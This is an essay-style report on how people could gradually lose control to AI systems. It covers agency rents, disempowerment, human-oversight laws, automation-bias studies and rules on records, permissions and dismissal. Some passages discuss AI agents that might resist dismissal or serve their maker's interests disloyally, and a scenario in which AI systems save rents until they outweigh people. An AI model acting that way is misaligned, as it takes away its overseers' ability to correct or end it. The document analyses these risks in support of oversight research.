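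Armstrong chose rulers who had lost their thrones, so his examples can't show how often rulers lose them. A fair test would compare rulers who had able ministers with rulers who had mediocre ones. The examples also don't show that intelligence was to blame. Richard had armed men and a claim to the throne, and a duller uncle with both would have been about as dangerous. Hanson may therefore be right that cleverness alone doesn't make agents worse. But he expects modest losses, which depends on somebody enforcing the terms. Nobody enforced them for Edward, and he lost everything.

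Armstrong also pointed out that a model that makes every agent perfectly rational can't show what happens as agents become smarter. In a separate exchange with Christiano, Hanson said that some models do pair a perfectly rational agent with a less rational principal, and that these don't produce huge extra rents. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020) looked for models with a principal less rational than the agent. They searched for a long time and asked several specialists in contract theory, but had found only two, which is very little evidence for either side.

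Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario needed unusually large rents. He said it didn't, because AI systems could save ordinary rents until they had more influence than people. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a landowner's property is worth 1,000 and returns 5 per cent a year. Her steward keeps 10 of the 50 and she spends the other 40, which is more than she could have earned without him. If he invests his 10 each year at the same rate, after *n* years he has

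10 × (1.05ⁿ − 1) / 0.05

His savings pass 1,000 in year 37, which makes him as rich as she is. He never took more than 1 per cent of the value of her property in a year, and hiring him made her better off every year. The result depends on him saving everything while she saves nothing.

Economic models of agency measure what a steward takes, but Carlier and Davidson conclude that the models don't cover what he does with it. If he uses it to hire soldiers and seize the owner's house, her loss doesn't count as an agency rent. The Carolingians' rise to the crown depended on using land in this way to gain armed followers.

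They are more hopeful about using new models to estimate how large AI systems' rents might be. Rents should be higher when tasks are complex and hard to monitor, and lower when systems that are easy to copy compete with each other. They warn that existing models are too sensitive to their assumptions to give a general answer. That warning seems right, and it weakens Hanson's appeal to the literature without supporting any particular forecast of disaster.

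Carlier and Davidson's least convincing suggestion is that people would promptly stop using AI systems that they could no longer hold to their terms. The housing association could cancel its planner but keeps renewing because it has nobody else to plan the repairs. The planner has no savings, and its hold on the association comes from its records and the departure of staff. A theory that measures rents in money could easily leave out both.

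### When institutions no longer need people

So far the people at risk have been masters, but in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) are concerned with the general population, whose position is closer to that of the servants. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well because people direct them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people's labour and cooperation. That need gives institutions a reason to treat people tolerably even when nobody makes a demand.

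A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research linking this need to public education and wider political rights, since governments wanted skilled workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police, and they can refuse an order. For over a century, about 60 per cent of US output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Firms make what people want largely because people earn money by working.

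AI could remove this need without any system seizing power or malfunctioning. A firm that insists on human staff loses business to one that doesn't, much as Butler's mill owner did when he refused the better loom. As wages fall, people have less to spend and firms have less reason to supply them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less responsive to its citizens.

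The state could tax the profits and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Changes in the economy, the state or the culture may each weaken people's control over the other two. For example, companies could use their new wealth to lobby for looser rules. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose their say. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses outbid them.

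They suggest measuring how many major decisions AI systems make, limiting what those systems may own, and strengthening democratic institutions. They expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, because a country that accepts them may fall behind one that doesn't. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

Weber's remark about slaves seriously weakens this argument. Slaveholders needed their slaves' labour and gave them no say in return. Being needed helps people only if they can refuse, as a union can when it goes on strike. A narrower argument still holds, which is that AI takes away a source of influence from those who had it. How much influence they would have left is uncertain. Pensioners no longer sell their labour, but politicians court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But pensioners live in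 states that still need other people's work, and Norway still taxes its citizens, so neither example shows what would happen if a state did not need its people at all.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism. He thinks *Gradual Disempowerment* treats technology as too autonomous. In its scenario, each loss of influence leads to another, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Sociologists who study conflict would expect organised resistance, which could slow, redirect or reverse the process.

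People also react to what they expect. Jedlička gives the classic example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, a movement against AI could form well before most people had lost any influence. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, and suggests that it could be as disruptive as the technology itself. If he is right, the future is harder to predict, but not necessarily safer.

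Jedlička slightly overstates the omission. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and they explain why regulation might fail. But they say little about who would oppose whom or how successfully, and a forecast of permanent defeat has to address both.

The answer probably depends on timing. Wikipedia's contributors won limits on ClueBot while the encyclopedia still needed them to write it. At the housing association, two surveyors could have stopped repairs in year two by refusing to work, but by the end of year five the association was about to have no surveyors.

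## Does a human with the final say keep control?

If a law requires a person to approve what an AI system proposes, the organisation has to keep at least one person to do it, even if the work no longer needs anyone. Lawmakers have mostly relied on this kind of human oversight, in which a person can understand, refuse, correct or stop what an AI system does. The board of the invented housing association approved the repair plan every year and still lost control, which shows why such oversight might not be enough.

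### What the main rules require

| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People can understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | No significant decision about a person by automation alone, with exceptions | In force, with a reform under discussion |
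| EU Platform Work Directive | No dismissal by algorithm, and human review of significant decisions | National laws due on 2 December 2026; most states were late |
| California's SB 947 | No discipline or dismissal by software alone | Signed in September 2026; applies from 1 July 2027 |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons | People control the decision to use them | A political commitment since November 2024 |

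Article 14 is the most detailed of these rules. The consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can monitor them, interpret their output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. High-risk systems include many that employers use to recruit and assess staff and that banks use to judge borrowers. For face recognition and other remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities.

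Suppliers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes an uneven division of responsibility for this bias between the supplier and the organisation that uses the system. The supplier can add a warning or a stop button, but the organisation decides how many cases the overseer must handle in a day.

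The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reported in April that the European Parliament and the member states wanted to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU adopted the change on 29 June, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

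Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that these could reduce human intervention to a formality. The group's later *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the member states have since agreed a negotiating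 position, but talks can begin only once the Parliament has its own.

The Platform Work Directive covers people who get work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) puts their number at 43 million and says the directive bans firing by algorithm. The Commission also emphasises access to human review and the right to contest decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*. A less noticed provision requires platforms to give human reviewers the competence, training and authority to override the software, and forbids platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so.

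Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia fully met the deadline for turning the directive into national law, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). A few others had parts of it in place. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight states, including Germany, that had not published a draft.

California's law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the result and must tell the employee in writing that it used the system. The employer may not use output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The penalty is $500 per violation. The law is narrower than a version the governor vetoed in 2025, which would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors,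 according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

The weak point of the statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, is that it allows the reviewer to corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse scanner shows that a worker packed 80 items an hour against a target of 100. A reviewer who opens the scanner's records will find the same figure. If the scanner was broken for part of the shift, she would learn this only from the worker or a supervisor, and the law allows her to ask them but does not require it.

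The statute also does not define "primarily relies", as The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out. An employer could therefore claim that it relied more on a manager's judgement than on the score. However, once somebody shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it either did not primarily rely on the system or followed the rules.

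The commitment on nuclear weapons is the shortest of the five. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. They did not specify what that control involves or how to verify it. A president who had six minutes to respond to a computer's warning would still meet the commitment.

### When the recommendation is already the decision

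A company that wants to avoid Article 22 could have an employee sign every automated recommendation, then argue that a person made the decision. The EU's highest court dealt with a similar argument in 2023.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to delete the parts she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its general method for calculating scores, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

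In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision where the score plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit. The court reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, that SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and that the score affected the applicant significantly, because the referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Article 22 then prohibits producing such a score unless one of the exceptions applies.

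The court was also concerned that the applicant could be left with a right to an explanation but no way to get one. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, because it would not have made a decision. The bank would have to explain its refusal but generally couldn't, because it did not have the information behind the score.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank held formal authority over the loan, but the score carried much of the real authority. The court attached legal duties to that real authority. On this reasoning, Article 22 still covers the score when a bank clerk signs the decision but nearly always follows the score.

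The judgment leaves open how much reliance is too much. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, stresses that the court's conclusion rests on a factual finding about what banks do. That finding could differ for another score, and counting refusals may not show how much a bank relies on the score. Suppose a bank refuses 97 out of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of those 97 without seeing the score, for example because they had no income, the score changed about 7 outcomes. If the staff would have refused only 30, it changed about 67. The bank could check by having staff assess a sample of applications with the scores removed.

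Article 22 also protects only the people whom decisions are about. If the housing association were in the EU, the surveyor who lost his contract because of the planner's scores might have a claim. The board has lost control of its repair plan, but it would have no claim because a plan for roofs is not a decision about a person.

### How much can one person check?

Suppose an AI system produces 200 proposals a day and one person must approve each of them. If she works eight hours with no breaks or other tasks, she has 2.4 minutes per proposal. That is enough time to read a summary, but probably not to open the underlying documents, call a contractor and think about whether the proposal makes sense.

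If a proper check takes half an hour, she can do sixteen a day, or 8 per cent. If four of the 200 proposals are seriously wrong and she picks her sixteen at random, she will find none of the four on about seven days in ten. The association's manager has the same problem over a year. Sending a surveyor to each of nine hundred jobs for half a day would take 450 days of work, which would occupy both surveyors for the whole year.

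The reviewer could check only the proposals that matter most. If fifteen of the 200 involve most of the money or danger, she can examine all fifteen in seven and a half hours and approve the rest without review. This is a good policy, but if the AI system picks the fifteen, she will miss any important proposal it wrongly labels as routine. It is better to select proposals by price, safety and whether the decision can be reversed, because people can set these criteria in advance.

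More time would not solve everything, because people often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. A reviewer of a very reliable AI system may likewise miss a larger share of its errors because they are rare. The total number of errors would still fall, so this is no reason to prefer a worse system, but the reviewer would add less protection than her record on an older system suggests.

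### What reviewers do with bad advice

Experimenters can give people recommendations that the experimenters know are wrong and count how many people accept. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose job candidates for sixteen occupations. The researchers controlled the quality of the CVs and varied the names and other signs of race. Participants who had no AI advice, or advice without a racial preference, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI system favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90 per cent of cases. Some did so even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

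These participants had little at stake and were not choosing their own colleagues, so professionals might do better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed twenty hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. Those who received sound advice throughout scored 84.9 per cent on average, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent.

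That difference of 11.6 points is an average over all six cases. If the AI's advice did no harm in the three cases where it was correct, the loss in the three where it was wrong was about 23 points. The trial was small and used written cases, and a real system would rarely be wrong half the time. But the result is still awkward for Article 14, because these doctors had been taught more about AI errors than most overseers are likely to be.

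Experience helps people keep control more than instruction does, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast scans, each with a suggested classification that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
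| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. An employer who tested them only while they used a reliable system would conclude that cheaper readers could replace the experienced ones, and would discover the difference in skill only when the system failed.

A larger review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI system, the combination tended to do better than either alone. When the AI system was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse, so giving that person the final say can reduce accuracy.

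That is a serious objection to human oversight, but these experiments mostly measure whether people can find an answer the researchers already know. They provide much less evidence about disputes over goals. If the housing board rejects the roofs because it wants kitchens, there is no known correct answer that would show it made a mistake. A board might reasonably let the planner diagnose damp but insist on choosing the time horizon itself.

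From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but official records show that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Jędrzej Niklas, who studied the system, attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. The low rate alone is weak evidence that clerks lacked control, since they would also rarely need to change the category if the software were good. The reasons are stronger evidence, because lack of time and fear would stop a clerk from correcting a mistake she had noticed.

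For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that most rely on oversight that the experiments suggest people can't provide. He also argued that such policies do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and lets officials blame the person who approved the result when an algorithm fails.

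Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm first, and then to give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would have to approve both before the agency went ahead. This would be slow, and an agency could demand the same proof about its existing human procedures, many of which are also untested. But it rightly makes the agency prove that the oversight works, whereas most current rules require an organisation to show only that a reviewer exists.

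### Skills that fade

Even a good reviewer may lose skill over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with factories, power stations and aircraft. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then watches a process that nearly always works, and takes over when something goes badly wrong. This requires more skill than the old job did, but the operator no longer gets the daily practice that would maintain it.

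Bainbridge noticed that the problem is hard to see under an automated plant's first supervisors, because they learned the work by doing it, as their successors never did. At the housing association, the old manager had done the work herself, while her successor has spent his time reading summaries. Bainbridge also thought that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators get the fewest chances to practise. Few companies that bought software to save money would welcome that expense.

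The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied nineteen experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards.

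The researchers did not randomly assign examinations to the two periods, so something else may have changed, most plausibly workload. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired doctors may miss more. The size of the fall is also uncertain, since anything from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points would fit the data reasonably well. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to mark adenomas, a habit that is perhaps easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma within three months.

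In randomised trials, doctors have generally detected more adenomas with AI switched on. A hospital could therefore accept some loss of unaided skill, provided the software keeps working and someone can still tell when it fails.

An experiment with airline pilots suggests that thinking skills fade before manual ones. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand quite well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. An overseer of an AI system mostly needs thinking skills, because she has to notice when the plan has stopped making sense but doesn't have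 to do the work herself.

### What makes a refusal real

People do sometimes reject what a system tells them, even under great pressure. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported the warning as a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed no missiles. He was right, but his superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep the log properly.

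Petrov had little time, but he had independent information and the competence to use it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue for similar conditions in scientific work. Approval, they say, is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, request further checks, and actually override or escalate the recommendation. Otherwise it risks becoming "ceremonial", and the person may take the blame for an outcome he could not meaningfully control. They add that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved joint performance. This is unsurprising where the same system produces both the explanation and the recommendation.

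There is decent evidence that independent information helps. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software gave call workers a risk score for each family. A technical fault made it display some wrong scores. The workers did not know about the fault, but they followed the recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form an opinion without the score. Because the study took place in a real workplace, it is stronger evidence about jobs than an online experiment would be, but it covers only trained staff in one office.

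An organisation can also make reviewers think before they see the recommendation. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) studied nineteen veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think first, including a delay before the advice appeared, in an experiment with 199 people. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chooses its software by user satisfaction will tend to avoid them.

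The veterinary result also shows why a high refusal rate is a poor measure of control. Suppose ten of 200 proposals are bad. A reviewer who rejects twenty at random will stop one bad proposal on average, along with nineteen good ones. A reviewer who rejects only eight, six of them bad, is far more useful. If managers set a target for refusals, they will probably get more random rejections.

A better test is to plant errors. Airports insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see, and record whether the screeners notice. The housing association could add five deliberately bad jobs to each month's plan, see how many the manager caught, and withdraw the rest before anyone started work. This might also help him stay alert, because errors would no longer be so rare. Someone other than the planner would have to write the bad jobs, and would need to know enough about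 buildings to make them plausible.

There is less evidence on penalties. The Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors and the directive's protection for reviewers both suggest that penalties matter, but neither shows how much difference protection makes. Penalties can also be unintended. If a reviewer with 200 proposals a day has to write a page to reject one but only click to approve it, every rejection leaves her less time for the rest. An employer could require a short reason for either decision, or let her send a doubtful case to a colleague without giving a reason.

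None of these conditions helps if the organisation can't cope with the consequences of refusing. The manager may have a free afternoon, a surveyor's report and a sympathetic board, and be sure that the plan is wrong. But he will probably still approve it, with a note of concern, if rejecting it would leave the association with no repairs at all. A rule that kept last year's plan in force would help him only if someone at the association could still carry it out.

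## Which rules would keep records, mandates and dismissal in human hands?

Staff at the housing association could still carry out last year's plan only if the association had, much earlier, kept records that people can read, set an end date for the planner's authority, and retained at least one employee who knows how to plan repairs. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed rules on all three, but seldom with a reversal of control in mind.

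Two proposals come close to addressing this reversal of control. Dorri and Zwick wrote their six design principles to correct a memory power asymmetry, but between firms and their customers rather than between people and AI systems. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that people may keep only nominal authority over what AI agents do and may lose the skill to judge it. Their main aim, however, is to let very large numbers of AI agents hire one another safely. The other rules come from product safety, computer security, company law and efforts to prevent catastrophic accidents.

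| Rule or proposal | Status | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Six principles for AI memory | Idea | Fairer relations between firms and customers |
| Automatic logs for high-risk systems | EU law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Tracing faults in products |
| Permissions that are narrow and run out | Common practice in computer security; an idea for AI delegation | Preventing misuse and theft |
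| No legal personhood for AI | Law in a few US states | Keeping rights and liability with people |
| Outside audits of AI developers | Illinois SB 315, from 2028; voluntary pledges | Preventing serious accidents and misuse |
| Tested plans for leaving a supplier | EU law for banks and other financial firms | Keeping services running when a supplier fails |

Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these rules would prevent a reversal of control. A proper test would take several years and need organisations willing to risk ending up like the housing association.

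### Sharing the memory

Dorri and Zwick had shoppers and bank customers in mind, but each of their principles has a fairly natural equivalent in an organisation.

| Principle | For a firm's customer | For the housing association |
|---|---|---|
| Memory that serves the user's goals | The system asks now and then whether it still has the right goals | The planner asks the board every year whether it still wants a thirty-year horizon |
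| Transparency | Customers can see what the system has stored, learn why it used a record, and challenge it | Each proposal lists the records behind it, and staff can mark one as wrong |
| Forgetting | Old records expire, count for less, or need fresh consent before a risky use | A surveyor's mistake in year one stops affecting his score |
| Support for human memory | The system shows a past decision with its date, price and reasons | The planner shows the minutes instead of a one-line answer |
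| Separation by context | Viewing habits stay out of credit decisions | Complaints about damp stay out of decisions about rent |
| Outside oversight | Law limits storage and lets customers move their records; auditors inspect how firms use them | An auditor checks what the planner has stored and who has consulted it |

The first principle would have helped the board most, because a yearly question about the horizon would have alerted members who didn't know they had one. The question could easily become a formality, since a board that has always had a thirty-year horizon will tend to confirm it. It would work better if the board were also told what a different horizon would change, for example that a ten-year horizon would put the kitchens first.

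The paper also mentions symmetric access to records, meaning that both sides can consult the same history. This isn't a separate principle in the paper, and the closest ones are transparency and the right to move records. Symmetric access would help a tenant arguing about one phone call much more than a board with forty thousand documents to search.

Dorri and Zwick also predict that transparency will make people feel more fairly treated and trust the system more, even where the imbalance of memory does not shrink. This gives firms a reason to be transparent, but it is more of a concern for a board, because members who can look at a memory dashboard may feel informed without being any better at spotting a bad plan. An experiment on these principles should therefore measure how many bad proposals people catch, as well as how they feel about the system.

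A much older remedy is to write the reasons down where people can read them without the system. Some software teams already do this with "architecture decision records", short text files that give the situation, the decision and its expected consequences. The programmer Michael Nygard popularised the practice in 2011. The housing association's page about the horizon would have recorded the close vote, the lender's wishes and the planned review.

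If the board makes twelve important decisions a year and writes 400 words on each, after five years it will have a 24,000-word record that a new member can read in under two hours. Writing the record takes work, so the board may be tempted to have the planner do it, but new members would then again miss whatever the planner left out. It is safer for someone who voted to write up each decision the same week and for someone on the losing side to add a sentence.

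### Erasing and keeping evidence

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Suppliers and organisations that use the systems must keep the logs for at least six months, and suppliers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. If the association were in the EU, the Act would probably cover its planner, because the planner scores staff. The log might record that the planner ranked a roof above a kitchen at 2:00 a.m. on 4 March and that the manager approved the plan at 9:10 a.m. It wouldn't record why the association has a thirty-year horizon, and it might no longer exist if a board member asked about an old decision in year six.

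Logs still give AI agents an advantage over human agents, who don't produce a complete record of what they do. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026, Notre Dame Law Review) adds that developers can often read the intermediate reasoning an AI agent writes before a decision, but cautions that this text may not reflect how the agent actually reached it. Records of what an agent did are therefore better evidence than the reasoning it wrote down.

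Dorri and Zwick argue that people get along partly because both sides forget. Old quarrels fade, and someone who behaved badly at twenty can be a different person at forty. A system that keeps everything prevents this forgetting, so they want old records to expire. They also want auditors to be able to inspect logs of how firms use their memory. These demands conflict when a record due to expire is also evidence that auditors need.

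Suppose the surveyor missed a leak in year one and the planner has rated him lower ever since. Deleting the record would give him a fresh start, but it would also remove his best proof that he lost his contract over one old mistake. Whoever controls deletion can use it to hide their own errors and claim to be protecting privacy.

Courts face a similar problem with children's offences, and many American states seal the file so that employers can't see it but a judge can order it opened. An organisation could likewise move old records to an archive that an auditor can search but the AI system cannot. This would preserve the evidence while keeping it out of the system's everyday use. Someone other than the vendor would have to control access, and the archive should log what anyone deletes, when, and on whose authority.

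Sealing doesn't fully settle the conflict. Someone can still steal a sealed file, and the planner may still use lessons it drew from the file earlier. A tenant may also have a right to get her data deleted outright, although EU law exempts data needed for a legal claim. But minutes about a time horizon contain very little personal data, so an organisation can keep a record of its reasons for decades and still delete most of what it knows about individuals.

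### What the law expects of an agent

Under the common law of agency, a person who acts for somebody else has duties well beyond following instructions. Kolt uses these duties to work out what people should want from AI agents, without claiming that the law already applies to them. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, though it says this is the position "at present".

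One duty of a human agent is to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal any facts that she would want to know or that matter to the work. A human planner with the minutes in his files should have told the board that its review was overdue, without being asked. Kolt objects that nobody knows how to establish what an AI agent "knows". That problem is serious for facts stored in a model's weights, but less serious for a document in the AI planner's own store, where a designer could at least make the system look for review dates and conditions attached to its goal.

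A second duty is to use discretion as the principal would reasonably want, which sometimes means going back to ask. Kolt gives the example of telling an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying which website, what to sell or how to treat customers. A human agent given that instruction would have to interpret it under this duty. An agent's authority can also end automatically if circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. The new board's request for kitchens probably wouldn't end the planner's authority, because the principal in law is the association, not the nine people who wrote the goal. But a conscientious human agent would surely have taken the request as a reason to check whether the goal still stood.

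The third duty is loyalty. An agent may not profit secretly from the work, help the other side, compete with the principal or use her confidential information for other ends. Kolt points out that commercial companies build the leading AI agents, so an agent may serve its maker's interests even if it has none of its own. One remedy he discusses is to presume that an agent is disloyal until it explains how its action benefits the user. For routine repairs, this would produce many explanations that few people would read.

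Employers normally back up such duties with incentives, monitoring and penalties. All three work badly on AI agents, according to Kolt.

- Bonuses and profit shares rely on self-interest. An AI agent doesn't want money unless someone designs it to, and a system that did want money would have the very conflict of interest that agency law tries to control. Many failures also come from incompetence, which a bonus doesn't cure.
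- Monitoring is expensive when an agent works very fast and does unexpected things. People are also poorly placed to check a system that somebody bought because it outperforms them. A second AI system could do the checking, but it may have the same faults.
- Fines and prison don't deter a system that values neither money nor liberty. A principal can still end the relationship, though Kolt notes that this may be very costly where much depends on the agent, and that some agents might resist it.

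The housing association faces the milder half of that last problem. Its planner wouldn't resist cancellation, but the board can't afford it.

Kolt proposes new arrangements for inclusivity, visibility and liability. Visibility means logs, identifiers and better access for auditors. Liability means making the people who design, supply and use AI agents pay for the harm they cause, which would give a vendor a reason to keep someone competent watching. But liability requires a harm that somebody can sue over, and there is none in the association's case because its flats are dry.

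Inclusivity may even work against control. Kolt argues that AI agents should serve wider social interests as well as their users' wishes, since an agent loyal only to its user will readily harm others. That is a good argument for protecting third parties, but each added interest gives the agent another reason to refuse its principal's requests. Somebody also has to decide how much each interest counts, a question Kolt leaves open. If the vendor decides, customers lose some say over their own agents.

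### Permissions that run out

Tomašev and colleagues' framework gives an AI agent standing permissions for routine work that people can easily undo. For risky work, the agent gets access only for the duration of a single task, with a person's approval where appropriate. Permissions can also specify the operation, so that an agent may read a folder but not change it. When an agent passes part of a job to another, it hands over only the access that part requires. If an agent starts behaving strangely, its permissions and any it has passed down the chain lapse automatically.

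Much of this is feasible, because computer security teams have used temporary and narrow permissions for years. But the framework as a whole is a proposal, and the three researchers who proposed it report no experiments with it.

The framework could also speed up a reversal, because it gives agents with a good reputation more freedom and less supervision, while those with a poor one face spending caps and compulsory checks. The repair planner has an excellent reputation because its plans are accurate and people rarely reject them. The framework would therefore relax supervision of the planner in the same years that staff lose the ability to supervise it. Part of the planner's reputation would rest on its low rejection rate, which by then would be weak evidence of the plans' quality.

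The obvious correction is to make permissions depend on the principal as well as the agent. If nobody at the association can explain the planner's goal, or produce a rough plan without the planner, the planner's spending limit could fall from £5,000 to £500 until somebody can. The lower limit would be a nuisance, and a busy board would be tempted to abolish the rule instead of meeting the condition.

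When a person's assistant hires a second agent, which hires a third, and so on down a long chain of delegation, the person can hardly audit them all. Tomašev and colleagues suggest fixed points, which they call liability firebreaks, where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the person to renew its authority. Only stopping gives the person any control, but many customers would choose the other option, which amounts to insurance, because it doesn't interrupt them.

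The last agent in such a chain may hire a person. In agency law, an agent normally needs the principal's consent to appoint a subagent, except in an emergency. Kolt asks whether AI agents should be able to appoint people at all, and whether those people should report only to the AI agent or also to its principal. The second question matters more for control. A surveyor who thinks the morning's schedule makes no sense but can tell only the planner is like Forster's Vashti complaining about the music. A rule giving every worker a named human contact outside the system would be cheap, and the board would get information that the planner hadn't selected.

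Tomašev and colleagues are more concerned with how such workers are treated. They cite research that links algorithmic management in ride-hailing and delivery to stress and worse jobs. In their framework, a contract would protect the worker as carefully as the AI agent. It would include compensation for cancelled tasks and a right to renegotiate when circumstances change. The AI agent would avoid micromanaging, and would sometimes assign work to a group or go through a qualified human intermediary. These protections are sensible, but a worker can have all of them and still serve a goal that nobody remembers choosing.

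### End dates and successors

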